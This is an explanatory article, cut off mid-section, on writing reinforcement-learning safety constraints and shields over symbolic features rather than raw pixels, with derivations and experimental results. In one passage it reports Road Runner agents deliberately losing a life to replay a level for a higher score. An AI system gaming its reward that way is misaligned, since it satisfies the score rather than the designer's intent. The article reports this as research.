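# Safety constraints in reinforcement learning that read symbolic features instead of raw sensor data

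## Why safety constraints are usually written over a few features

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error how to act. A safety constraint is a rule that limits what the program may do, during training and afterwards. In many designs, the program chooses its actions from camera images or other sensor data, while the constraint depends on only a few named quantities, such as the position and speed of the nearest obstacle.

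### Reinforcement learning and three ways to constrain it

The learning program, called the *agent*, acts on an *environment*. The *state* is a complete description of the environment at a given step. The agent seldom has the full state and instead receives an *observation*. A *raw observation* is one that no program has interpreted yet, such as a camera image or a lidar scan. The agent then picks an *action*, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the *reward*. The agent picks actions using a rule called its *policy*, which training adjusts to maximize the expected sum of rewards. Later rewards usually count for less, so the sum is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with γ between 0 and 1.

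The sum of rewards that an agent learns to maximize accounts for safety only if someone includes it. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) divide the ways to add safety into three groups: a penalty in the reward, a limit on a separate cost, and a shield that blocks actions.

With a penalty, the designer subtracts points whenever the agent does harm. But an agent learning purely from experience has to do the harmful thing, or something like it, before the penalty can teach it anything. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tried penalties on Atari games. In Pong and Road Runner, they set the penalty higher than the most the agent could earn in a whole episode. The rate of harmful acts fell, but it did not appear to be approaching zero. In Pong, an agent that had mastered the game still attempted the forbidden move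 about once in a hundred episodes, because the network kept forgetting that the move was bad while learning continued. The attempts stopped only when the researchers switched learning off and made the agent always take its top-ranked action. Later agents may forget less, but an agent with no model of its world still has to make the mistake once.

A cost limit counts harm separately from the reward. Each step carries a cost, and the policy must keep the expected total at or below some number d. Because this limits only the average, a policy that crashes in one run out of ten complies if a collision costs 1 and d is 0.1. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, argue that many important rules have to hold at every step instead. For example, a robot holding a glass may let go only when the glass rests on a stable surface, and a single violation is irreversible.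 Common training methods also turn the limit back into a penalty and adjust its weight during training, so the policy can break the rule while it is still learning.

A *shield* intervenes before harm occurs. It contains a *safety check*, a function that takes a description of the situation and a proposed action and returns "allowed" or "not allowed". Some shields give the agent a list of allowed actions to choose from, while others replace the agent's choice if it fails the check. If no action passes, a *backup policy* such as braking or landing can take over. The check has to look ahead because a *hazard* includes any action after which harm is unavoidable, even if the harm comes much later. For example, a car that accelerates towards a wall has taken a hazardous action well before it hits the wall.

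A penalty or a cost applies after an unsafe event, so a signal such as a bumper switch or a lost life is enough to trigger it. A shield has to identify unsafe actions before the agent takes them. That requires a description of the current situation, and someone has to decide what the description includes.

### The Road Runner arrangement

Road Runner is an Atari game in which the player steers a running bird along a desert road while a coyote chases it. In the version researchers use, documented on the Farama Foundation's *RoadRunner* page, the agent observes a screen of 210 by 160 pixels, each with three colour values, and chooses from 18 actions. It earns 100 points for a pile of bird seed and 1,000 for getting a truck to hit the coyote.

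The game is a good test because an agent can sometimes raise its score by letting the bird die. Saunders and colleagues describe agents that learn to die on purpose at a precise moment on the first level, which makes them repeat part of it. They score more by doing this than by playing the second level, which takes a long time to master.

Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, gave the policy and the constraint separate inputs. The policy network receives the whole screen. Next to it runs a *feature extractor*, in this case a program that searches the screen for small template pictures and returns the positions of the runner, the car and the coyote. These positions are *symbolic features*, named quantities with a meaning that a person can state. The safety check compares each proposed action with the positions and with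 nothing else. (In a related system, Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020), in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, used a trained object detector in place of templates.)

The safety check leaves out bird seed because, on this account, seed greatly affects the score but not safety. The agent can still learn to collect it because the policy receives the pixels. Fulton and colleagues stress that satisfying a safety constraint is necessary for good behaviour but not sufficient. For example, a bird that keeps well clear of the car and the coyote satisfies the check but may score nothing.

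### Reasons for keeping pixels out of the rule

The most basic reason is that nobody knows how to write "unsafe" as a formula over pixels. A Road Runner screen is a list of 100,800 numbers between 0 and 255. Every such list is an image, but few of them make sense and nobody can describe which ones, as *CAMUS* (2019) observes of perception systems in general. A statement such as "for every image containing a pedestrian, the car brakes" can't yet be formalized, because no formula picks out the images with a pedestrian in them. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) attributes the difficulty to missing vocabulary, since a logical language needs names for objects and for relations between them, and a pixel array supplies neither. *CAMUS* restores named quantities by bringing in the simulator that drew the image, where the pedestrian is a parameter that somebody set.

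Safety requirements are often much easier to specify for a whole system than for its learned components. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) consider it hard, perhaps even impossible, to specify formally what some learned components should do, but straightforward to specify that a vehicle keeps a minimum distance from every object while it moves. Enforcing that rule requires a way to measure the distance. In *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) consider this requirement a serious defect, because each new concept in a rule, such as a gripper "holding" or "dropping" an object, may need another detector with its own calibration errors. They propose instead comparing the current image with reference images in a pretrained network's embedding space. An engineer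 still has to choose the reference images, and a calibration procedure has to determine how close counts as a match.

Proof is the next consideration. Fulton and colleagues describe the usual material of verification tools for physical systems as 10 to 15 differential equations over the positions and velocities of the vehicle and the relevant obstacles. Some tools handle far more dimensions, but only for restricted kinds of system and rule. Their textbook case is a car approaching a stop sign. The car may accelerate only if

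2b(m − x) ≥ v² + (A + b)(Aε² + 2εv),

where x is the car's position, v its speed, m the position of the sign, A the maximum acceleration, b the braking force (in effect, the deceleration) and ε the longest time between two decisions. The inequality holds exactly when the car could accelerate for the whole interval ε, then brake, and still stop by the sign. At 10 metres per second, with A = 2, b = 5 and a decision every tenth of a second, the sign has to be at least 11.4 metres away. A theorem prover can show that a car obeying this condition never passes the sign, however many decisions it makes. No comparable proof can start from the camera image, because the theorem needs m and the image only depicts it.

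Model checking, which computes what can happen from every state of a finite model, benefits even more from omitting features. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018) built a shield for the maze game PAC-MAN. The full game has about 10⁵⁰ states, because each extra dot can be present or eaten and so doubles the count. Dots affect only the score, and leaving them out reduces the count to about 10¹². That reduction let the researchers split the problem into pieces of roughly a million states and compute the shield for their largest maze in about six hours.

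The shield's benefit varied between mazes. In a small maze with one ghost, it raised the share of games won during training from 4 to 84 per cent. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, the agent won no games with or without the shield, although its average score improved with it. The shield checked only ten steps ahead, too few to keep the agent from being surrounded. Könighofer and colleagues report that current shields handle environments with billions of states and that real applications may need far more, so designers still have reason to drop variables. The same applies when the model is learned. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses sampled data to estimate only the transition probabilities that are relevant to the safety rule.

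Leaving the reward out also makes a constraint reusable. If a designer changes the reward for bird seed, or sends a delivery drone to another address, the rule about collisions stays the same. Hunt and colleagues criticise earlier methods for requiring the symbolic features to describe the reward as well, which tied the safety mechanisms to one task. However, a new task may expose the agent to dangers that the old rule doesn't cover, even if the definition of harm hasn't changed.

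Labelling also takes less work, because a feature extractor has to find only the objects that the check uses. In one of Hunt and colleagues' test games, the agent collects X marks and avoids O marks, and the detector locates the agent and the O marks but not the X marks. On a real road, this could save a lot of labelling, since most of what a camera records is irrelevant to collisions.

Finally, people can read a rule over features and dispute it. An engineer can object that b in the stop-sign inequality is too optimistic for a wet road, and someone who knows Road Runner can ask why the check omits land mines. Neither needs to know anything about the policy network. When a network learns the check from images, there is no list of features to inspect, so critics have to look for failures by testing.

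A drawback of writing constraints over features is that a proof about the check covers only the features, so whether the guarantee holds in the world depends on the extractor and the choice of features. Hunt and colleagues' safety theorem, for example, shows that the *extracted* positions obey the rule at every step. Extending that result to the actual objects requires assuming that the detector's error stays below a known bound. The theorem also assumes a correct *dynamics model*, a description of how the features change after each action. Könighofer and colleagues attach the same condition to shields generally. The guarantee is relative to a model of the world, and if the model lacks something that matters for safety, the shield cannot protect against it.

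### A wrong feature and a missing feature

If the coyote is 20 pixels behind the runner but the extractor returns 30, the check may allow a move that lets the coyote catch the runner. This is a *miss*, a hazard that the check lets through, and it is caused by a wrong feature. A person can measure the true distance on the screen, so an engineer can collect labelled screens, find out how large the errors get, and make the check require that much extra distance. This leads to more *refusals*, including refusals of safe actions. A better extractor reduces these extra refusals.

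A safety check can fail because a feature is missing, even when the features it reads are exact. Farama Foundation lists seven ways for the runner to lose a life: the coyote catches it, picks it up in a rocket or shoots it with a cannon, a truck hits it, it steps on a mine, it falls off a cliff, or a rock falls on it. The positions of the runner, the car and the coyote cover being caught and being run over, but not mines, cliffs or falling rocks. The remedies for a wrong feature don't help here, because the extractor would already score perfectly on any accuracy test, and keeping farther from the coyote doesn't protect the runner from a mine. If two screens have the same three positions but only one has a mine just ahead of the runner, a check that uses only the positions must give the same answer for both, so it either lets the runner step on the mine or forbids a harmless step.

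Some faults that look like errors in the dynamics model are caused by a missing feature. According to AtariProtos' *Road Runner* page, a history of the cartridge, the coyote can switch to rocket skates from the third stage onwards and outrun the bird for a while. The extracted positions are still correct, but the speed used for the coyote in the safety check is too low. A designer could assume skating speed at all times, but the check would then block some actions needlessly when the coyote is on foot. Alternatively, the designer could add a feature that records whether the skates are on.

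Steel shot looks almost like bird seed and earns the same 100 points, but once the bird has eaten it, the coyote can slow the bird down with a magnet. A designer who removed the seed from the constraint would have removed the steel shot for the same reason.

Designers can easily make omissions of this kind in good faith. Saunders and colleagues note that on the first level of Road Runner, the main way to lose a life is to touch the coyote, and that the cannons and rock slides come only on later levels. A designer who wrote the rule after watching the first level would have had little reason to think it incomplete. Someone has at least listed the ways to die in Road Runner, but Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone can do the same for a car in rush-hour traffic, where it may be impossible even to define precisely all the variables that a model of the surroundings would need.

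## Choosing the features and writing the constraint

A designer can write a feature-based safety check in five steps: list the harms, list the quantities that determine whether the agent can still avoid each harm, define the set of safe states, write a dynamics model, and work out which actions keep the agent inside the safe set. The harms come first because the relevant quantities depend on them. A designer who starts from what the object detector already measures has no reason to notice a harm that depends on something else.

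### From harms to quantities

It helps to describe each harm as an event that someone could recognise in a recording, such as a car passing a stop sign or a drone hitting a wall. The designer then asks what they would need to know a moment earlier to tell whether the event was still avoidable. For the car, they would need its distance from the sign, its speed, how hard it can brake, and the time until its next decision.

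The distance and the speed change as the car drives, so they become features that the extractor has to supply at every step. The designer can fix the braking force and the decision interval in advance as constants. Nobody has to measure these on the road, but each one is an assumption. If braking varies a lot, say between dry tarmac and ice, the road surface may have to become a feature, like the coyote's skates in Road Runner.

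Other moving objects add uncertainty as well as features. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020) includes adaptive cruise control among its test problems. In this problem, a car follows another as closely as it can without hitting it. The features are the gap between the cars and their relative speed. The lead car may accelerate or slow down at any time, so the dynamics model has to cover everything it might do.

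The safe set should contain only states from which the agent can avoid the harm indefinitely. This excludes some states where nothing bad has happened yet. For example, a car one metre from the sign and travelling at 10 metres per second hasn't passed the sign, but it can no longer stop in time.

### Worked example: stopping at a sign

Let x be the car's position, v its speed and m the position of the sign. The brakes slow the car at a rate B, and the program chooses a new acceleration at least once every T seconds. The harm is the car passing the sign, or x > m.

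A car braking from speed v takes v/B seconds to stop and averages half its initial speed, so it covers v²/(2B). The safe set is therefore every state in which

x + v²/(2B) ≤ m.

The left-hand side is the point where the car would stop if it braked fully from now on.

In the dynamics model, position changes at rate v, and the speed v changes at rate a, the chosen acceleration. The model also requires v ≥ 0, because braking stops a car but doesn't make it reverse.

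Suppose the program chooses some a ≥ 0 and the car keeps accelerating for the whole interval T. It covers vT + aT²/2 and reaches speed v + aT. If it then brakes, it needs another (v + aT)²/(2B) to stop. The action is safe if both distances together fit into the space that remains:

vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2B) ≤ m − x.

Multiplying by 2B and collecting terms gives

2B(m − x) ≥ v² + (a + B)(aT² + 2Tv).

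This is the stop-sign condition of Fulton and colleagues, with B in place of b, a in place of A and T in place of ε. Checking the projected stopping point after the full T seconds is enough, because accelerating only moves that point forward. If it is still short of the sign then, it was short of the sign throughout the interval.

With v = 10 m/s, B = 5 m/s², a = 2 m/s² and T = 0.1 s, a car that accelerates for one interval covers 1.01 metres, reaches 10.2 m/s and needs another 10.40 metres to stop, for a total of 11.41 metres. If it brakes at once, it needs 10 metres. A car between 10 and 11.41 metres from the sign can still stop, but only if the check prevents it from accelerating. A longer decision interval widens this gap considerably. If the program decided only once a second, the car would need 25.4 metres to accelerate safely.

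Fulton and colleagues give the car only two choices, braking fully or accelerating at the maximum rate, and their formula can fail if gentle braking is also allowed. Take a car moving at 1 m/s that slows at 2 m/s², with a decision every second. It stops after half a second, having covered 0.25 metres. In the formula, however, the speed keeps falling to −1 m/s, which gives a required distance of only 0.1 metres. A car 0.2 metres from the sign would pass the check and overrun the sign by 5 centimetres. To allow gentle braking, a designer has to add a separate case for a car that stops within the interval, where the required distance is v²/(2|a|).

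Copying a published formula can also introduce errors. The signs in the corresponding example by Hunt and colleagues are inconsistent, and as printed, the formula has the vehicle moving away from the obstacle it is supposed to avoid. Trying a formula on a few numbers catches both kinds of mistake.

### From a proof to a check on actions

The derivation covers one decision followed by braking. A car makes thousands of decisions, and showing that it never passes the sign takes a proof about all of them. Fulton and colleagues and Hunt and colleagues write such claims in *differential dynamic logic*, a formal language for software that controls a physical system. A typical claim has the form

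Init → [(Ctrl; Plant)*] Safe.

Ctrl lists the controller's possible choices, and Plant contains the equations of motion. The star means that the two alternate any number of times, and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". The whole line means that if Init is true at the start, Safe is true after any number of rounds, whichever choices the controller makes. For the car, Ctrl allows full braking at any time and acceleration only when the inequality holds.

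KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for this logic, checks every step of a proof, but the user may have to supply the main idea. This is an *invariant*, a condition that stays true from one round to the next. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the invariant for a train that has to stop before the end of its permitted track. This invariant matches the car's safe set, x + v²/(2B) ≤ m.

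The proof needs three facts about the invariant. It is true at the start, because Init includes it. It implies that the car hasn't passed the sign, because v²/(2B) can't be negative. And each round preserves it. When the car brakes fully, the projected stopping point stays where it is, since every metre the car covers shortens its remaining braking distance by a metre. When the car accelerates, the point moves forward, but the inequality ensures that it doesn't pass m before the next decision.

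The proof treats A, B and T as symbols, so it holds for any positive values. An engineer can enter the numbers for a particular car without redoing the proof.

Ctrl describes every action that a safe controller may take, rather than choosing one, so a safety check, or *monitor*, can be extracted from it to test whether Ctrl permits a proposed action. As long as the car carries out only actions that pass the monitor, the theorem covers its behaviour, even if the policy is a neural network that nobody has analysed. Hunt and colleagues have to assume that at least one safe action is always available. In the car example the proof establishes this, because Ctrl always permits braking and braking never breaks the invariant.

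A theorem prover works on formulas instead of checking states one by one, so position and speed can take any real value. But an expert has to write the equations and find the invariant, and this gets harder as the model approaches the 10 to 15 equations typical of such work.

### Computing a shield for a finite model

If a model has finitely many states, a program can compute the shield without a person supplying an invariant. Könighofer and colleagues describe two ways to do this.

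One way to build a shield is to solve a *safety game*, in which the environment is an opponent that always picks the worst possible outcome. The program marks the unsafe states as dangerous and works backwards from them. It marks another state if every action the agent could take there lets the opponent reach a marked state. It repeats this until it finds no new states to mark. In an unmarked state, the shield allows only the actions whose every outcome is unmarked.

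Könighofer and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone flying between buildings in a south-westerly wind. In one cell of their map, the drone can fly north or east, and the wind may carry it into a building either way. The program marks that cell, then looks for cells from which the wind can force the drone into it. The computation time is proportional to the size of the graph of states and moves, and the program needs only a list of possible outcomes, not their probabilities.

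A safety game treats a rare gust of wind the same as a common one, which may leave the agent with few allowed actions or none. *Probabilistic model checking* replaces the opponent with probabilities. For each state and action, the program computes the probability of reaching an unsafe state within h steps if the agent behaves as safely as possible after the action. The shield allows the action if this probability is at most a threshold. The computing time grows in proportion to the number of states, the number of actions and h. The designer usually has to limit h because a small risk at every step becomes a near certainty over unlimited time.

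In a second drone experiment, the wind had a 5 per cent chance of displacing the drone at each step, and the shield looked 20 steps ahead. With a risk threshold of zero, the drone learned to take a long detour around a building. With thresholds of 3 and 5 per cent, it flew between the buildings but kept slightly farther from the walls than an unshielded drone. At these two thresholds, it also learned faster and earned more reward than with no shield or the zero-risk shield.

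Both methods depend on the number of states, and each added feature multiplies that number. Six features with 10 values each give a million states, and ten give 10 billion. Some shields handle billions of states, but a general-purpose tool may reach its limit much sooner. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) describe TempestPy, a library that connects a shield-computing tool to standard training software. It stores every state individually, and they acknowledge that this restricts it to small state spaces.

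### How finely to divide a quantity

To build a finite model of a car, the designer has to divide position and speed into intervals, which together form a grid of cells. The shield treats every state in a cell the same way, so it has to block an action throughout the cell if the action is unsafe in any one of those states.

Suppose the cells are 2 metres long and 2 m/s wide. A car at 10.5 m/s with 13 metres to go needs 11 metres to stop, so it is safe. But the same cell includes a car at almost 12 m/s with only 12 metres to go, which needs over 14 metres, so the shield has to treat the whole cell as unsafe. Smaller cells mean fewer safe states are treated as unsafe, but halving the width of every interval multiplies the number of cells by four with two features and by 64 with six.

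Errors of this kind can spread through the whole grid. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a point circles the origin, with an obstacle in the middle. A point that starts outside the obstacle never touches it. On a grid with cells of width 1, however, some cells next to the obstacle contain a state that moves into an unsafe cell, so the program marks them unsafe. It then marks their neighbours unsafe for the same reason, until no safe cell remains.

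The researchers then describe the same system by angle and radius. The radius never changes as the point circles, so a point outside the obstacle stays in its ring of cells, and the program marks only the obstacle. The number of cells hardly matters here, but it helps to use a feature that stays constant as the system moves and whose intervals line up with the edge of the safe set.

Changing the features can make a shield much faster to compute. *Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates a tool for computing shields on a bouncing ball that a player has to keep in motion. The player can hit the ball every tenth of a second, but only when it is at least four metres up. With height and velocity as features, the tool used a grid of 1,430,000 cells and took 218 seconds. A coarser grid blocks more actions than necessary and may leave no action that the tool considers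 safe. Replacing height with mechanical energy, which stays constant while the ball is in free flight, reduced the grid to 1,300 cells and the computation time to 5 seconds.

Designers therefore have good reason to look for a combination of measurements before they refine a grid. The car's projected stopping point is one such combination, because it stays constant under full braking. Finding one usually takes knowledge of the physics. Brorholt and colleagues relied on it in two of their three case studies from 2024 and used a heuristic search in the other.

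### Speed, past cost and other history

A list of features is complete only if the current values, together with an action, determine the range of values that can follow. Position alone is not enough. At 12 metres from the sign, a car travelling at 10 m/s may still accelerate, while a car travelling at 11 m/s needs 12.1 metres to stop and can no longer stop in time. If the check reads only the distance and the car can reach 20 m/s, the check has to forbid acceleration anywhere within 42.8 metres of the sign, so a car that had stopped 30 metres short could never move up to it.

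Software can also hide such an omission. Uppaal Coshy lets users leave variables out of the grid. It simulates the system from one decision to the next, starting each simulation with the omitted variables at their initial values. Brorholt and colleagues warn that this can produce an unsound shield. If a designer left a car's speed out of the grid, for example, the tool would compute the shield as though the car made every decision at its starting speed. Their rule of thumb is to omit a variable only if it has the same value at every decision or is used only to keep score.

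Sometimes the missing information lies further in the past. A rule that limits a total, such as the time a robot spends in a hazardous area, depends on how much of the allowance the robot has already used. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with two paths that cross inside such an area. Suppose the limit is 10 seconds. One path spends 7 seconds in the area before the crossing and 2 after it, while the other spends 2 before and 7 after. Both comply, but a robot that switches from the first path to the second at the crossing spends 14 seconds in the area. Its position and speed at the crossing don't show how long it has already been there.

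Sootla and colleagues solve this by adding the remaining budget to the state. The budget z starts at the limit d, and after each step with cost l it becomes

z′ = (z − l)/γ,

where γ is the discount factor for costs. With no discounting, γ is 1 and the update is a plain subtraction. In the example, the robot on the first path reaches the crossing with 3 seconds left, which rules out the 7-second route. One extra number replaces the whole history.

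A limit on the probability of harm also depends on the past, but a running total doesn't solve the problem as neatly. Könighofer and colleagues describe an agent that chooses between a safe action and one with a 10 per cent chance of failure at each of four steps, under an overall limit of 10 per cent. At every step the shield computes that the agent could stay within the limit by taking the risky action once and then behaving safely, so it allows the action. An agent that takes it all four times fails in about 34 per cent of runs.

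Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that no shield can fully fix this. In their counterexample, the agent moves left or right at random, with equal probability. On each side, it can choose a harmless action or one that is certain to cause harm, and the overall probability of harm must not exceed 50 per cent. A policy that chooses the harmful action on only one side complies, but one that chooses it on both sides does not. When the agent is on the left, the shield can't observe what the agent would have done on the right, so it has to block some policies that comply or allow some that don't.

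Heck and colleagues also tested shields that keep a tally of the risk taken so far. If the shield assumes the safest behaviour on branches it can't observe, the agent may exceed the limit. Assuming the most dangerous behaviour keeps the agent within the limit, but in their tests such a shield allowed no more actions than one that permits no risk. They had more success with shields built from recorded histories, which permit a recorded choice only if the worst combination of permitted choices stays within the limit.

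In one test, an agent managed a device's power to serve as many requests as possible before the battery ran out. The limit on the probability of reaching a bad state was 0.05, but the agent's probability was 0.479 with or without a common type of probabilistic shield. The shield built from histories reduced the probability to the limit and allowed 85 per cent of the agent's choices, compared with 77 per cent for a zero-risk shield. A version that ignored history did almost as well in this test, but in a drone task with a limit of 0.2 it allowed only 24 per cent of choices, compared with 66 per cent for the version that used history. The models in these tests had between 15 and 87,000 states.

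A rule that some event must never happen avoids these complications. If the features fully describe the current state, a shield for such a rule needs no memory and can be completely safe while allowing every safe policy. This is a practical reason to prefer this kind of rule wherever the environment permits one.

### Models should predict too many outcomes, never too few

No dynamics model is exact, so the designer has to choose which kind of error it makes. Anderson and colleagues use two models of each environment. One gives the actual probabilities of what happens next. The other, which they use for verification, gives a set of possible next states and only has to include every state that can really occur. The shield allows an action if every state in the set is safe. Including unnecessary states can therefore make the shield refuse a safe action, while leaving out a possible state can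 make it allow an unsafe one.

The stopping car shows how large the two errors are. Suppose the designer assumes B = 5, but the road is wet and the true value is 4. The check lets a car travelling at 10 m/s accelerate when it is 11.41 metres from the sign. The car then needs 14.02 metres to stop, so it overruns the sign by 2.6 metres. If the designer instead assumes B = 4, but the road is dry and the true value is 5, the check prevents the car from accelerating between 14.02 and 11.41 metres from the sign. The car could accelerate safely there, so it loses a little time.

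A coarse grid can be safe for the same reason. In the method of Brorholt and colleagues, a cell leads to every cell that any of its states can reach. The grid therefore includes every real movement and some impossible ones, so a shield that is safe on the grid is also safe for the original system.

However, computing every reachable cell exactly is often infeasible, so Uppaal Coshy estimates the connections by simulating a limited number of states from each cell. These samples may miss a rare movement, which could lead the shield to allow an unsafe action. In a test of 10,000 simulated two-minute runs, the ball never came to rest under a policy trained with the shield, which puts the chance of failure per run below 0.053 per cent with 99 per cent confidence. This is good evidence about this policy in the simulator, but it is weaker than the theorem, which would cover every policy.

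An overly cautious constraint can also make the agent perform worse. For each of their ten test problems, Anderson and colleagues wrote a simplified model by hand, using straight-line upper and lower bounds where the true equations contained sines and cosines. In four of the ten, an agent whose shield stayed fixed during training performed worse than one whose shield the system kept improving. However, in eight of the ten problems, computing new shields took 87 per cent of the training time on average.

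Feng and colleagues reduce the caution by estimating what the designer didn't know. In one of their train models, the actual acceleration is θu + φ, where u is the commanded acceleration and θ and φ are unknown. The shield starts from pessimistic bounds on both, which imply weak brakes. As the train measures its own acceleration, a statistical procedure narrows the bounds, and the shield permits more actions. The designer has to prove that narrower bounds can never turn a safe state into an unsafe one. The procedure estimates only the unknowns in the designer's model, so the narrower bounds may be wrong if, for example, the brakes fade when hot and the model has no term for temperature.

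### How much work the model takes

Recent work has made shields easier to use but has not made the models they require much easier to write. According to Pranger and Könighofer, a major obstacle used to be connecting the tools that compute shields to the software used to train agents. With their library, a user can request a shield in a few lines of code, for example by asking for the lowest probability of reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps and setting a threshold of 0.05. But the user also has to supply a model of the environment in a specialised modelling language, and Pranger and Könighofer call building faithful models a "formidable challenge".

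In MiniGridSafe, a collection of small grid worlds with slippery tiles and hostile characters, the program that defines each world also generates the shield's model automatically, so the model always matches the world. In one of these worlds, an unshielded agent kept slipping into lava throughout training, while shielded agents did so only rarely. The result shows that shields work well when the model is right, but it is weak evidence of how they would perform on a road or in a warehouse, where no program contains the rules and someone has to work them out.

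A shield's guarantee depends on how well the designer chooses the features and writes the constraint. Fulton and colleagues point out that if the equations of motion don't match the car, the condition on acceleration will be wrong too, and they recommend checking the equations continually while the system runs. Anderson and colleagues worry that users will describe the environment badly and then trust the word "verified". Heck and colleagues prove their results for a complete model of the environment. Most designers of shields model only the features relevant to safety, and Heck and colleagues leave to future work the question of which guarantees still hold in that case.

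The user of TempestPy also has to write the feature extractor. In a grid world, the extractor can read the agent's coordinates directly, but when the observation is a camera image, it has to find the objects first.

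## Extracting the features from images and training under the constraint

In a simulator, the program that draws the camera image also stores every position and speed, so the simplest feature extractor reads them from memory. According to Hunt and colleagues, every earlier method for enforcing formal constraints during learning did this. Nobody has to label images, and the features are exact, which helps when testing a new safety check because any harm that still occurs must come from the constraint or the dynamics model. This approach doesn't work for a robot with a real camera, which has no stored record of the exact positions and speeds of the objects it sees.

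Even with exact measurements, the designer has to choose how to define features. In *Managing Action Preconditions in Neuro-Symbolic RL*, Oswald, Deuser and Bräunl (2026) write rules about when a robot may grasp a block. One of their features, whether the gripper is at the block, is true when the gripper is higher than the block and the horizontal distance between them is below a threshold. The simulator supplies the distance, but a person has to pick the threshold.

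Template matching works on the image itself and needs only a small picture of each object. Fulton and colleagues used it in FOSSIL, their Road Runner system. Template matching suits Atari games, which draw an object from nearly the same pixels every time. On a real road, the same car appears at many sizes and angles and in different light, so a fixed picture matches poorly. Fulton and colleagues acknowledge that FOSSIL offers no way to ensure that its template matching is robust. They suggest verifying how an extractor behaves over time, for example by checking that a car doesn't vanish from one frame to the next, but say this requires better verification tools.

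### A detector trained on pasted pictures

Hunt and colleagues replaced the templates with a trained object detector in a system called Verifiably Safe Reinforcement Learning (VSRL). The builder supplies one picture of each safety-relevant object and one picture of the background. A program pastes the objects onto the background at random positions, with flips and rotations, and trains the detector on the resulting images, using the known positions as the correct answers.

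For each type of object, the detector produces a map at a quarter of the image's resolution. Each cell holds the probability that an object of that type is centred there. A cell counts as a detection if its probability is at least 0.5 and no neighbouring cell has a higher one. Two further outputs correct the rounding error that the coarse map introduces.

This takes very little effort, but the detector never trains on a real screen from the game. Hunt and colleagues chose the best version by testing on 5,000 more pasted images, so a good score doesn't show that the detector can handle anything the pasting program leaves out, such as an unusual background. The detector also works in greyscale, so it can't distinguish a hazard from a harmless object if they differ only in hue. It returns positions, but the braking condition also requires a speed, which a builder has to calculate from successive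 detections or take from another sensor.

During training, the policy receives the image and proposes an action. The detector extracts the positions from the same image, and a safety check derived from a KeYmaera X proof tests the action against them. If the check refuses the action, the program picks one at random from the actions that the check allows, with equal probability. The environment then carries out the chosen action and returns the reward. The learning algorithm itself needs no changes. Hunt and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method, and compared VSRL with PPO alone in four small environments:

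- In XO, the agent gains a point for each X it collects, loses a point for each O it touches, and loses 0.01 points per step.
- In adaptive cruise control, a car has to follow another without hitting it or falling too far behind.
- In goal-finding, the agent has to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle, which would end the episode.
- In pointmesses, the agent earns reward for clearing up messes and then has to reach a goal. If it hits an obstacle, the obstacle disappears and new messes take its place.

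| Environment | Final reward, PPO | Final reward, VSRL | Unsafe actions, PPO | Unsafe actions, VSRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XO | 10.5 | 10.5 | 7,500 | 0 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 529 | 967 | 13,983 | 0 |
| Goal-finding | 0.233 | 0.228 | 3,733 | 0 |
| Pointmesses | −0.25 | −0.225 | 3,819 | 0 |

The figures are medians over at least four runs, and the counts of unsafe actions are totals for all of training. In XO, the constraint did not reduce the reward. In cruise control, it nearly doubled the reward, probably because keeping a safe distance is most of the task. In the other two environments, both agents struggled to learn the task, so their similar rewards are weak evidence about the constraint's effect on reward.

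The zeros are a strong result for the detector and check combined. However, the detector looked for every type of hazardous object in these environments, so the experiments don't test what happens when the features leave out a type of hazard.

### What the safety theorem proves

Hunt and colleagues' safety theorem rests on four assumptions:

1. The detector places every relevant object within a distance ε of its true position, and the designer knows an upper limit on the number of objects.
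2. The agent starts in a safe state, and as long as it takes only safe actions, at least one safe action remains available.
3. The dynamics model covers every possible change. If an action can lead from one image to another, the model allows the positions extracted from the first image to change into those extracted from the second.
4. The abstract description of the controller covers the agent's actions in the same way.

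They call these assumptions mild and reasonable for most practical systems. The first is demanding because it rules out any detector that ever misses an object. The third is stricter than it looks because it applies to extracted positions. Suppose a stationary obstacle is at pixel 50, and the detector returns 51 in one frame and 49 in the next. Both readings are within one pixel of the truth, so the first assumption holds for ε = 1. But the extracted obstacle has moved two pixels, which contradicts a model in which obstacles stand still, so the third assumption fails even though the physics is right. A designer can fix this by adding the jitter to the model, but that leads to more refusals.

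If the assumptions hold, the theorem guarantees safe(ψ(s)) for every image s the agent encounters, where ψ is the detector. This means that the *extracted positions* satisfy the rule. The proof shows that each step preserves the invariant, and it never uses ε.

For the world to be safe as well, the rule also needs a large enough margin and has to cover every way in which harm can occur. If the detector can misplace both the agent and an obstacle by ε, the distance between them can be wrong by 2ε. In their worked example, Hunt and colleagues bound the error by ε/2 and require a separation of more than ε, which is consistent. But a builder who bounds the error by ε, as in the first assumption, and still uses the example's formula gets only half the necessary margin. No theorem about ψ(s) can establish that the rule covers every way in which harm can occur.

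### Symbols learned from broken rules

In *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Han, Dastani and Wang (2026) train a network to extract features without using pictures of the objects. The network learns from a single yes-or-no label that records whether an action broke a rule.

One of their tests is Visual Sudoku, in which the agent fills in a grid one cell at a time and sees the board as an image of handwritten digits. The designer writes three things by hand:

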